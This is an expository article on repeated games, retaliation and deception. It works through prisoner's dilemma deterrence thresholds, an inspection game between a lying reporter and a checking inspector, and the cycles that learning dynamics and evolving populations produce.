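# Why learning agents switch between honesty and deception when opponents can retaliate

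## Repeated games, retaliation and deception

In game theory, a repeated game is one that the same players play over many rounds, reacting to what happened earlier. Repetition makes retaliation possible because a player who has lost by another's action can respond by lowering the other's payoff. It also creates more opportunities for deception, because players who have met before hold expectations about each other, and a player can profit by creating a false one. When the players also learn from their results, they can alternate between honesty and deception. Deception is profitable while others trust the deceiver, but they learn to stop trusting or to retaliate, which makes honesty the better choice. Once honesty has restored trust, deception becomes profitable again. Researchers have looked for this pattern, and for whatever stops it, in inspection games, evolving populations, reinforcement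 learners (programs that learn by trial and error from rewards), programs that play the board game Diplomacy, and language models.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of this work starts from one small game in which two players simultaneously choose either to cooperate or to defect, which means acting to gain at the other's expense. The table shows the payoffs, with the row player's first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
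|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma gets its name from a story about two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to testify against each other, but the game is older than the story. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation usually get the credit for it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). In early 1950, they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row.

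A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others do. Defecting earns 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector, so it is the best response to either move. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

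Some games have no equilibrium in which each player settles on a single action. Suppose two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The loser would always rather have shown the other side, so the only equilibrium is for each player to show heads with probability one half. This is called a mixed equilibrium because players choose between actions at random, with probabilities that neither can gain by changing alone. Each action in a player's mix must earn the same on average, since otherwise the player would do better by dropping the worse one. The prisoner's dilemma has no mixed equilibrium, because defection earns more than cooperation whatever the other player does.

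### When the threat of retaliation is enough

Repeating a game changes how players weigh their choices, provided they care about later rounds. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 is worth 2.7 now if it comes in the next round and 2.43 if it comes in the round after that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that reading δ as the probability of another round instead makes little mathematical difference.

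Two common rules for retaliating are grim trigger and tit for tat. Under grim trigger, a player cooperates until someone defects, then defects forever. Under tit for tat, a player cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. John Nash described grim trigger when the game was new, in his comments on a draft of Flood's report, and pointed out that it is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end.

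Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Discounted Repeated Games*, work out how patient the players must be for grim trigger to hold, using the same four payoffs. A player who faces grim trigger can cooperate throughout or defect now and live with the consequences:

- Cooperating forever brings 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).
- Defecting brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

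Cooperation is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by (1 − δ) turns this into 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The defector gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round, so the threat of retaliation deters defection only if players value the next round at least half as much as the current one. If the temptation payoff rises from 5 to 10, the one-off gain becomes 7 and the threshold rises to 7/9. Jackson and colleagues give the general threshold in *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games* as M/(M + m), where M is the largest gain from a single deviation and m is the smallest loss per round of punishment. The threat is also credible, because once both players are defecting, neither can do better by cooperating alone.

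A discount factor above the threshold makes lasting cooperation possible, and no more than that. Permanent defection by both players remains an equilibrium however patient they are. By the "folk theorem" of repeated games, so does a great deal in between: for any fraction of rounds one cares to name, there is an equilibrium in which the players cooperate in just that fraction. A known last round is worse still. Nobody can retaliate after it, so both players defect in it. That leaves nothing to protect in the round before, and the argument runs all the way back to the start. (Real people mostly ignore this. In long games of fixed length they behave much as they do in open-ended ones until the last few rounds.)

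Milder retaliation deters defection only if players are more patient. Northwestern University's *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a set of notes to accompany a textbook, analyzes a rule that punishes for a set number of rounds and then forgives. To deter defection, the discount factor δ must be at least about 0.618 with two rounds of punishment and about 0.544 with three. The notes use payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, but the same thresholds apply here because in both games the gain from defecting equals the loss per round of punishment. Under tit for tat, a player who defects once and then returns to cooperating is punished for only one round. That player gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, so deterrence requires 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3.

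Tit for tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Entrants in the second had all seen the results of the first. But in the closest replication, held for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book, it came fourteenth out of fifty, and the general view now is that a strategy's success depends heavily on who else is playing. Tit for tat also does badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other copies the defection a round later, the first copies that, and they trade defections indefinitely. With the payoffs above, each then averages 2.5 a round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating.

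### What concealment does to the threshold

All of this assumes that the other player sees every defection. Suppose instead that the other player notices a defection only with probability q, and that an unnoticed defection goes unpunished. In the plain game, victims can always tell, because they receive 0 instead of 3. This case therefore requires a setting in which victims can't infer the defection from their own payoff, for instance because results arrive late or depend partly on luck.

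The gain from defecting is still 2. The punishment, 2 per round from the next round on, now arrives only with probability q. Cooperation holds when the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

2 ≤ q × 2δ/(1 − δ), which gives δ ≥ 1/(1 + q).

When q = 1, this is the earlier threshold of 1/2. It rises to 2/3 if half of all defections go unnoticed, and to 10/11, or about 0.91, if nine in ten do. If no defection is ever noticed, no discount factor below 1 is enough. If δ is read as the chance of another round, the game must last at least 1 + 1/q rounds on average, which is two rounds when every defection is noticed, three at q = 1/2 and eleven at q = 1/10. A player who plans to keep defecting until the other notices faces the same threshold, because each unnoticed defection leaves the position unchanged.

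A player with δ = 0.6 cooperates under full observation, because defecting would gain 2 and lose 3. When half of the defections stay hidden, the expected loss falls to 1.5 and the same player defects, although no payoff in the table has changed. Concealment therefore encourages defection, as impatience does. It can also vary from one round to the next, because the defector can try harder to hide and the victim can try harder to look.

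The formula makes grim trigger look better than it is because it leaves out false alarms. A single false alarm would end cooperation permanently, even though nobody had defected. Published proofs tend to state their assumption about observation explicitly. For example, *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a paper on language-model agents that gossip about one another, includes a game in which a donor gives up c so that someone else gains b. It proves that, with "perfect public monitoring", meaning that everybody sees every defection, grim trigger sustains giving when the discount factor is at least c/b.

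Without that condition, cooperation can fail entirely instead of only facing a higher threshold. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) considers players who observe each other imperfectly. They can detect defections better if they randomise their own moves, which means sometimes defecting themselves, but this depends on knowing the discount factor precisely. The observations may also be independent of each other and private, so that neither player knows what the other has noticed. In that case, without precise knowledge of the discount factor, the only equilibrium in the paper's prisoner's dilemma is perpetual defection.

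### Defection, deception and talk

Defection and deception are different, though writers on the prisoner's dilemma often use one to stand for the other. Deception is behaviour that gives another player a false expectation from which the deceiver gains. Two players who have never communicated, and who both defect as each expected, have deceived nobody. This definition does not require intention, which makes it easier to apply to computer programs, whose intentions are hard to establish. It does not require words either, so a player can deceive by cooperating for ten rounds to make the other lower their guard, and then defecting.

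The economist Joel Sobel makes similar distinctions. In *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel 2019), whether a message is a lie depends only on its accepted meaning, while whether it deceives depends on how the audience interprets it. A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but it deceives no one. The published version of the paper defines a message as deceptive if it leads to beliefs farther from the truth than some other message the sender could have sent. Sobel treats harm as a separate question. His definition is narrower than the one above because it covers only messages, and wider because it does not require that the sender profit.

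A broken promise is an action that differs from the one the agent announced or agreed to, and it falls between defection and deception. It is easier to measure than lying or deception because it requires only a record of what the agent announced and what it then did. But a broken promise alone is weak evidence of deception, since the agent may have changed its plan in good faith after the announcement, or the listener may never have believed the announcement.

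Promises in these games are usually cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, such talk should be worthless. Each player wants the other to cooperate, whatever they plan to do themselves, so a cheat has as much reason as an honest player to promise cooperation. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024) shows more generally that if a sender with private information always wants the receiver to take the same action, no equilibrium message carries any information. There is also always a "babbling" equilibrium in which talk is uninformative, even when it could be informative. Informative talk needs some overlap between what the two sides want. In Farrell's example, two firms are considering a market with room for only one. Each would like to be the one that enters,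 but both want to avoid entering together, so talk helps them, though only partly.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, dispute both the view that communication leads to efficient results and the view that it is never credible. Repetition is one reason to take a middle position. A listener who discovers a broken promise can ignore the next one, and a sender nobody believes cannot deceive anyone. Sending a message still has no direct effect on payoffs, but being caught in a lie lowers the sender's later payoffs, so a sender may tell the truth for a while to protect a reputation.

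### Three kinds of oscillation

An agent's moves, its learned policy or a population can swing back and forth between cooperation and defection, or between honesty and deception.

An agent that plans to alternate between cooperation and defection changes its moves but not the rule behind them. In the version of the game with a temptation payoff of 10, two players who take turns defecting average 5 a round each, against 3 for steady cooperation, so alternating is a sensible agreement and involves no deception. Theorists usually rule this out by requiring the payoff for mutual cooperation to be at least the average of the best and worst payoffs. The standard payoffs meet this requirement, since 3 is more than 2.5. Two tit-for-tat players trading defections after an accident look the same from outside, although neither planned to alternate. A player who randomises as a mixed equilibrium prescribes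 also looks the same at a glance.

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. A learning agent revises this rule as results come in, and may cooperate early in training, defect later and then cooperate again. The survey *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how agents that learn alongside each other can enter "an endless cycle of adapting" to one another.

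The share of cooperators in a population can rise and fall without any individual changing its strategy. As in the models of evolving populations, this happens because individuals with higher payoffs multiply faster.

Turning off learning is a good way to test whether an agent switches between honesty and deception as part of its policy or because learning keeps changing that policy. The agent will keep switching in the first case, but in the second it will keep the policy it had when learning stopped. Studying a population requires tracking individual agents as well as totals.

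### Why one agent's learning unsettles the other

Learned policies keep changing largely because each learner is part of the other's environment. Suppose agent A plays against agent B at δ = 0.9, and B uses grim trigger. Cooperating throughout is worth 30 to A and defecting throughout is worth 14, so A learns to cooperate. But B is learning too, and as long as A cooperates, B gets the same payoff from grim trigger as from unconditional cooperation, so nothing in B's experience reinforces the threat to retaliate. If B drifts into cooperating unconditionally, defecting throughout becomes worth 50 to A, and A switches to it. B then gets 0 every round and has to change as well. Whether the two return to cooperation depends on how they learn.

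This is called non-stationarity. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), an agent's expected return can change even when its own policy and the rules of the game stay fixed, because the other agents have updated their policies. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) calls this the "moving target problem". An agent alone in a stable environment can settle on one optimal strategy and stop learning, but when other agents are learning too, the optimal strategy changes as they do. According to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), the effect is stronger when agents know less about each other's policies, which suggests that an agent that hides what it is about to do also makes it harder for the other agent to learn.

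The usual mathematical guarantees for reinforcement learning don't hold when other agents are acting too, because they assume that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the agent's own action. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an overview of the theory, uses the term "independent learner" for an agent that ignores this problem and optimises as if its surroundings were fixed. Outside a few special cases, such learners may never converge on a stable policy, though in practice they sometimes do well enough.

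## A reporter who may lie and an inspector who may check

Honesty and deception can alternate even in a game with only two players and two actions each. In an inspection game, a reporter files either an honest or a false report. The inspector can't tell which it is, and either trusts it or gives up some payoff to check it. The table shows their payoffs, with the reporter's first.

| | Inspector trusts | Inspector checks |
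|---|---|---|
| **Reporter is honest** | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| **Reporter lies** | 1, −3 | −2, −1 |

A lie deceives the inspector only if the inspector trusts it without checking. The reporter then gains 1 and the inspector loses 3. An inspector who checks loses 1, whether or not the report is true. If the check reveals a lie, the reporter loses 2, which is the retaliation in this game.

No pair of fixed actions lasts. An inspector who faces an honest reporter saves money by trusting, but a reporter whom the inspector trusts does better by lying. Lies make checking worthwhile, and checks make honesty the better choice again. The only equilibrium is therefore mixed. Write x for the probability of a lie and c for the probability of a check:

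- Lying earns 1 with probability 1 − c and −2 with probability c, which averages 1 − 3c. Honesty earns 0, so the reporter is indifferent when c = 1/3.
- Trusting earns −3x on average and checking earns −1, so the inspector is indifferent when x = 1/3.

In equilibrium, the reporter lies a third of the time and the inspector checks a third of the time. The reporter's average payoff is 0 and the inspector's is −1, and 2/9 of all reports are lies that the inspector doesn't check. Each player's probability depends on the other's payoffs, because it has to make the other indifferent between their two options.

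### Once round the cycle

Players who start somewhere else have to learn their way to the equilibrium, if they get there at all. Under replicator dynamics, a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Lying earns 1 − 3c and the average reporter earns x(1 − 3c), so lying exceeds the average by (1 − x)(1 − 3c). The same calculation for checking completes the pair of equations, in which a dot means a rate of change:

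ẋ = x(1 − x)(1 − 3c)

ċ = c(1 − c)(3x − 1)

The variables x and c can be shares of two populations, one of reporters and one of inspectors, or probabilities in two learners' policies. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) obtains the same equations for players who keep a running total of what each action would have earned and favour the actions with higher totals. To keep these totals, the inspector must eventually find out how many of the trusted reports were lies, which is a generous assumption.

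One quantity never changes as the players learn:

K = ln x + 2 ln(1 − x) + ln c + 2 ln(1 − c)

The first two terms together change at the rate ẋ/x − 2ẋ/(1 − x), which equals (1 − 3x)(1 − 3c) after substituting the equation for ẋ. The last two together change at the rate (3x − 1)(1 − 3c), which is the negative of that, so K stays constant. K is highest at the equilibrium and falls without limit towards the edges, where one action dies out. The points with any given lower value of K therefore form a closed loop around the equilibrium, and the players move around it forever.

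If lying starts at 33% and checking at 10%, lying is profitable because checks are rare, so it becomes more common. Once more than a third of reports are false, checking becomes profitable too and starts to rise. Lying peaks at 65% when checking reaches 33%. After that, lying loses money and declines, but checking keeps rising because lies are still common. Checking peaks at 65% when lying is back at 33%. Lying then continues to fall, and inspectors check less as they find fewer lies. Lying reaches its low of 10% when checking is down to 33%, then recovers to 33% as checking falls to 10%, which returns both to their starting values. Close to the equilibrium, a cycle takes 3π, or about 9.4, units of time. Cycles that pass near the edges take much longer.

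Nobody plans this alternation. It happens in the learned policies or in the populations, and it would stop if learning stopped. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) compares such cycles to a mass on a spring. One player's strategy corresponds to the mass's position, the other's to its momentum, and a constant like K to the energy. A mass on a frictionless spring never comes to rest, and these learners keep cycling because their dynamics have no equivalent of friction.

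Over a full cycle, however, the average rates of lying and checking equal their equilibrium values. Dividing the equation for ẋ by x(1 − x) gives the rate of change of ln(x/(1 − x)), the log-odds of lying, and that rate is 1 − 3c. The log-odds return to their starting value after each cycle, so 1 − 3c must average zero and c must average 1/3. The equation for ċ gives an average of 1/3 for x in the same way. The share of reports that are lies and get through also averages its equilibrium value, 2/9, and so do the two players' payoffs, at 0 and −1. Cycling therefore doesn't change either player's long-run payoff, but it does affect anyone who has to rely on the reports during a stretch when more lies get through.

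### What a harsher fine changes

Suppose the reporter's payoff from a caught lie is −F instead of −2. The expected payoff from lying is then (1 − c) − Fc, and the reporter is indifferent when c = 1/(1 + F). The equilibrium probability of lying stays the same because the inspector's payoffs have not changed.

| Fine for a caught lie | Checking | Lying | Lies that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 33% | 22% |
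| 4 | 20% | 33% | 27% |
| 9 | 10% | 33% | 30% |

A harsher fine leads the inspector to check less often, but the reporter still lies as often as before, so more lies succeed. The inspector's average payoff stays at −1 because the losses from these extra lies cancel out the savings from fewer checks.

Raising the fine does reduce lying at first. If it jumps from 2 to 9 while both players are at the old equilibrium, the expected payoff from lying falls to 1 − 10/3, or about −2.3, and reporters stop lying. Inspectors then catch fewer lies and check less often, and once checking drops below 10%, lying spreads again. Over the whole new cycle, reporters still lie a third of the time on average, so measuring honesty only soon after the change would make the fine look more effective than it is.

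All this depends on the inspector continuing to adjust the checking rate. An inspector who fixed it permanently at slightly above 1/3 would make lying unprofitable and lose about 1/3 a round instead of 1. With a fine of 9, the loss would be about 0.1, so an inspector who can commit benefits from harsher fines. But the commitment is hard to keep, because an inspector who sees only honest reports always does better by skipping the next check. A learning inspector faces the same pressure as a learning grim-trigger player whose threat nobody tests.

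Reducing lying between players who both adapt requires changing the inspector's payoffs. If a check lowers the inspector's payoff by k and a trusted lie lowers it by L, the reporter lies with probability k/L. When L is 3, halving k from 1 to 0.5 reduces the probability of lying from 1/3 to 1/6.

### How far the result extends

The inspection game is not zero-sum, because both sides lose when a check exposes a lie. But learning depends only on the payoff differences between a player's own options, and those are the same as in a particular zero-sum game. In that game, the reporter wins 1 from the inspector for a trusted lie or a checked honest report, loses 1 for a caught lie, and breaks even for an unchecked honest report. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) note in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* that every two-by-two game whose best replies form a cycle has such a zero-sum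 equivalent. The replicator orbits of such a game are all closed, whatever the exact payoffs.

With more actions, the orbits need not close, but something almost as strong holds. Mertikopoulos and his co-authors proved that in any two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, almost every path returns as close as one likes to its starting point, infinitely often. Their proof tracks the differences between the running totals for each action, and it has three steps:

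1. The total for an action grows at a rate that depends on what the opponent does, and not on the player's own probabilities. As a result, a cloud of starting points changes shape as it moves but never shrinks or swells.
2. A constant of motion, of which K is an example, keeps the differences from running off to infinity.
3. A cloud that keeps its volume while moving in a bounded space cannot keep finding new room, so it must come back over ground it has already covered. Henri Poincaré proved this in 1890 while studying the motion of three bodies under gravity.

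The result covers a large family of learning rules called "follow the regularized leader". Each player picks the mix of actions with the highest total payoff so far, after subtracting a penalty that favours spreading probability over several actions. The penalty affects the shape of the players' paths but doesn't stop them from cycling, even if the two players use different penalties. The players still have a strong guarantee on their average payoff. Up to time t, sticking to any one action would have earned a player at most a constant divided by t more per unit of time. A learner that cycles can meet this guarantee just as well as one that settles down.

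If some actions are never worth using in equilibrium, the players drop them and cycle among the rest. They settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and neither player randomises in it. *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning* (Czechowski and Piliouras, 2022) shows that the replicator equations cannot produce chaos in games with two players and two actions each, whatever the payoffs.

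### When the average fails too

The guarantee about averages goes back to a rule called fictitious play, in which each player chooses the best response to how often the other has used each action so far. Economists saw this rule as the natural justification for expecting people to reach a Nash equilibrium until Lloyd Shapley published a counterexample in 1964.

A continuous version of the rule goes through four stages in the inspection game. In the table, an action's lead is how much more it would have earned in total than its alternative.

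| Stage | Time spent | Lead of lying over honesty | Lead of checking over trusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies, trusted | 3 | 0 to 3 | −6 to 0 |
| Lies, checked | 1.5 | 3 to 0 | 0 to 3 |
| Honest, checked | 3 | 0 to −6 | 3 to 0 |
| Honest, trusted | 6 | −6 to 0 | 0 to −6 |

The lap takes 13.5 units of time. The reporter lies for 4.5 of them and the inspector checks for 4.5, a third of the lap in each case. The leads end exactly where they started, so the next lap takes just as long. As laps accumulate, each one has less effect on the overall frequencies of lying and checking, which converge to the equilibrium.

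In Shapley's game, each player has three actions, and play cycles through six stages. The game has one equilibrium, but play spirals away from it, and each lap is longer than the last by a constant factor. The latest lap always makes up a large part of the history, so the overall frequencies never settle. Biggar and Papadimitriou cite a later theorem that extends this to other two-player games with an equilibrium that uses every action. In these games, the averages don't converge if fictitious play follows a repeating sequence of more than four stages. If an inspector has several kinds of check and a reporter has several kinds of lie, even their long-run averages may not settle, unless the game is equivalent to a zero-sum one.

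Biggar and Papadimitriou contribute a test for whether a given cycle is stable, meaning that play which starts nearby ends up following the same cycle. Each change of action in the cycle multiplies the running totals by a matrix, and the product of these matrices describes one full lap. The cycle is stable if the product's largest eigenvalue is greater than 1, no other eigenvalue is as large, and its eigenvector gives a direction from which play follows the sequence. Each lap is larger than the one before by a factor equal to this eigenvalue. The test takes polynomial time, and its result for fictitious play also holds for the replicator equations. Finding the stable cycles of a large game is still harder than checking a given one.

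The inspection game fails this test because its laps neither grow nor shrink, so a nudge moves the players to a neighbouring loop, where they stay. Shapley's cycle passes, which makes it a better forecast of play than the equilibrium. Some theorists have therefore proposed using the average over the cycle as a prediction. Biggar and Papadimitriou point to several laboratory studies in economics that explored whether this average describes human play better than the Nash equilibrium.

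### Why learning in steps spirals outward

Real learners update in rounds rather than continuously. The standard discrete version of the replicator equations is the multiplicative weights update. After each round, the reporter multiplies the odds of lying, x/(1 − x), by exp(ε(1 − 3c)), and the inspector multiplies the odds of checking by exp(ε(3x − 1)). The step size ε sets how fast they learn.

Discrete learning steps push the players outward, however small the steps are. Continuous learning follows a loop exactly, while a discrete step moves along the loop's tangent. When plotted in log-odds instead of probabilities, the loops are rounded, so the tangent lies outside the loop and each step lands on a slightly larger one. Close to the equilibrium, the distance from it grows by about 23% per circuit at ε = 0.1 and by about 2% at ε = 0.01.

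*Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) proves that this outward movement never stops. In its general form, K is a sum of logarithms weighted by the equilibrium probabilities. Each round moves K away from its equilibrium value by an amount that depends on how much the payoffs of a player's actions differ. For any constant step size up to 1/4, with payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, players who start away from the equilibrium approach the edges, where at least one action has a probability near zero. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) shows the same movement when the players use different step sizes, and even when the steps shrink over time.

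Cheung and Piliouras (2020) proved in *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* that starting points arbitrarily close to the equilibrium can lead both players to put nearly all their probability on one action. They stay there for a long time, because an action whose probability has fallen to a tiny δ needs at least on the order of (1/ε) ln(1/δ) rounds to recover. Then they move away and later return to similar extremes. In the inspection game, this would mean long periods of nearly complete honesty and trust, each ending in frequent lies that the inspector is slow to respond to. The timing is also hard to predict, because small differences in the starting point grow exponentially.

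Agents built on neural networks change their probabilities indirectly, by adjusting the parameters that determine them. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) studies this indirect learning in zero-sum games. When each player has two actions, the players typically still move in closed loops, and discrete steps still push them outward. The parameters can also stop responding, leaving players stuck at points that are not equilibria of the game.

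### Damping the cycle

A small change to the update rule can make the spiral turn inward. Under multiplicative weights, the reporter responds to the latest checking rate. An "optimistic" reporter responds to a forecast, 2cₜ − cₜ₋₁, which assumes that the last change will repeat. If checking has just risen from 20% to 25%, the reporter acts as though it were already 30% and cuts back on lying sooner. The inspector extrapolates the lying rate in the same way. These earlier responses damp the cycles. At ε = 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium shrinks by about 19% per circuit instead of growing by 23%.

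The forecast needs enough weight, and the steps must not be too large. Hadiji and Sachs (2026), in *Stability and Convergence of Optimistic Exponential Weights with Asymmetric Step Sizes*, multiply the predicted change by a factor m, so that m = 1 gives the rule above and m = 0 gives the plain rule. At m = 1/2 or less, fully mixed equilibria of zero-sum games remain unstable because the correction is too weak to overcome the outward drift. At m = 1, they prove that play converges from any interior starting point if the product of the two players' step sizes is at most 1/6, provided that payoffs are at most 1 in absolute value and there are finitely many rest points. The inspection game meets these last two conditions. Because only the product matters, the reporter can take large steps if the inspector takes small enough ones.

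Both players need to forecast. If only one does, the correction almost cancels the drift in a linear approximation of the inspection game, but the cycle still grows by about 0.1% per circuit at ε = 0.1. The effect of forecasting also depends on the type of game. Cheung and Piliouras showed that in coordination games, where both players want the same outcome, optimistic updates are unstable while plain multiplicative weights are well behaved.

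Convergence can also be too slow to be useful. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, traced the delay to equilibria in which some action is rare. A path around such an equilibrium spends most of its time near the edges, where the damping almost vanishes. This problem arises in the inspection game when a check barely lowers the inspector's payoff. If a check lowered it by 0.03 instead of 1, lying would fall to 1% in equilibrium, but even close to that equilibrium the damping per round would be about 22 times weaker. For two-by-two games, Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved that at some point in the first T rounds, the amount that the players could gain by deviating falls to roughly 1/√T. Their probabilities may still be far from the equilibrium when that happens.

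Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, attribute the slowness to memory. A learner that weighs its whole past equally changes course only after new results offset the large lead that its current choice has built up. Such a learner can still converge eventually, and *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (2026) offers a proof of convergence for a much wider class of smooth zero-sum problems, provided that the step size is constant and small enough.

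One way to make a learner forget is to reward it in every round for randomising between its actions. This is also regularisation, but the penalty in "follow the regularized leader" affects only the choice of a mix, not the running totals. Suppose each player receives a bonus of τ times the entropy of their own mix, which is highest when both actions are equally likely. In the continuous model, the log-odds of lying then change at the rate 1 − 3c − τ ln(x/(1 − x)). The last term pulls the odds back towards even and makes the effect of old experience fade at the rate τ. The region covered by any set of starting points now shrinks steadily, which rules out closed loops, and play converges from every interior starting point.

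The bonus moves the point where the players settle. With τ = 0.1, each circuit near that point is about 60% smaller than the last, but the reporter ends up lying 31.4% of the time and the inspector checking 35.9% of the time, instead of a third each. A smaller bonus brings them closer to the true equilibrium but damps the cycle more slowly. In discrete rounds it also requires smaller steps, because the inward pull has to be stronger than the outward drift. At τ = 0.1, the step size must stay below about 0.44, and that limit shrinks roughly in proportion to τ.

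## Populations that cycle between defection, reciprocity and trust

An inspector who sees only honest reports stops checking, and lying becomes worthwhile again. Similarly, when nobody in a population defects, individuals who would retaliate do no better than those who wouldn't, so the readiness to retaliate can die out, and defectors can then spread. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, found that populations can cycle repeatedly from always-defect to tit for tat, then to always-cooperate, and back to always-defect.

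The players in these models defect, but they exchange no messages, so they don't lie or break promises. Each individual also keeps the strategy it inherited, so only the mix of strategies in the population oscillates.

### Three strategies over ten rounds

Suppose that pairs from a large population play the prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier. The table shows each row strategy's total payoff against each column strategy.

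| | Always-cooperate | Tit for tat | Always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always-cooperate** | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **Tit for tat** | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| **Always-defect** | 50 | 14 | 10 |

A tit-for-tat player among defectors loses the first round and then defects like everyone else, which leaves it one point behind. It makes up for this when it meets another tit-for-tat player, because they earn 30 and a defector would have earned only 14. If a share p of the population plays tit for tat and the rest always defect, tit for tat does better when

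30p + 9(1 − p) > 14p + 10(1 − p), which gives p > 1/17.

For a game of n rounds, the required share is 1/(2n − 3). This is 1/5 for four rounds, the figure in *Optimal migration promotes the outbreak of cooperation in heterogeneous populations* (2012), and 1/3 for three rounds. With two rounds, tit for tat never does better.

Once the defectors have gone, tit for tat and always-cooperate behave identically. Both earn 30 against everyone they meet, so nothing keeps their shares fixed, and always-cooperate can become common by luck alone. Biologists call this neutral drift. A rare defector who enters the mixture earns 50 from each unconditional cooperator and 14 from each tit-for-tat player, while everyone else earns 30. If always-cooperate has a share a, defection pays when

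50a + 14(1 − a) > 30, which gives a > 4/9.

The population may look equally cooperative on either side of 4/9, so counting only cooperative moves would not reveal that it had become vulnerable.

Selection, like drift, can also move a population from tit for tat to always-cooperate. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) points out that tit for tat is the more sophisticated strategy because its players must watch what the other does, which may lower their payoff. In one example, Imhof and colleagues give tit for tat a complexity penalty of 0.8 and set the lowest payoff at 0.1 instead of 0. If the penalty is subtracted from the ten-round total, always-cooperate outgrows tit for tat whenever fewer than about one player in ten is a defector. Above that level, the benefit of being able to retaliate exceeds the penalty. The penalty also makes it harder for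 tit for tat to start spreading among defectors, because it needs a share of about 1/10 instead of 1/17.

### Why the population can spend most of its time on tit for tat

Always-defect is the only strict Nash equilibrium among the three strategies, meaning that a player who switches away from it while everyone else keeps defecting does worse. Tit for tat doesn't qualify, because a player who switches from it to always-cooperate does equally well. In an infinitely large population without mutation, a handful of tit-for-tat players could never reach the share they need to spread, so traditional theory predicted that defection would last.

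Imhof and his co-authors studied finite populations, where chance matters. They used the Moran process, a standard model of a population of fixed size. At each step, one individual reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member. The offspring usually inherits its parent's strategy but occasionally mutates to one of the other two. The population kept cycling through all three strategies, but its average over time could be concentrated entirely on tit for tat.

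A worked example helps explain why. The population has 100 individuals with the payoffs in the table, no complexity cost, and fitness equal to average payoff. Mutations are so rare that each mutant's descendants either take over or die out before the next mutant appears.

| Current population | Mutant | Chance that the mutant takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | Tit for tat | 4.2% |
| Tit for tat | Always-cooperate | 1% |
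| Always-cooperate | Always-defect | 41% |

A mutant with no advantage or disadvantage has a 1 in 100 chance of taking over the population, and tit for tat takes over from defectors about four times as often. It starts at a slight disadvantage, but a few lucky births are enough to bring it past the threshold where it does better than defectors. Always-cooperate displaces tit for tat slowly, through random drift, and defectors then overrun it quickly. The population therefore spends just under 80% of its time on tit for tat, 19% on always-defect and 2% on always-cooperate.

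The result depends on the population's size. With 1,000 individuals, 1/17 of the population is almost 60 players, and tit for tat seldom reaches that number by chance. By the same calculation, the population then spends more than half of its time at always-defect. Tit for tat can therefore dominate the long-run average, but the cycle alone doesn't guarantee it.

### Errors and vendettas

Players in the model so far never make mistakes. If they occasionally do, tit for tat performs much worse, because a single mistake makes two tit for tat players take turns defecting, which gives each an average payoff of only 2.5 a round. This pattern ends only when someone makes another mistake. Depending on who makes it and when, that mistake either restores cooperation or leads both players to defect in every round until yet another mistake interrupts them.

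In a long game, two tit-for-tat players spend half of their rounds in a vendetta, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting together. Their average payoff is

½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

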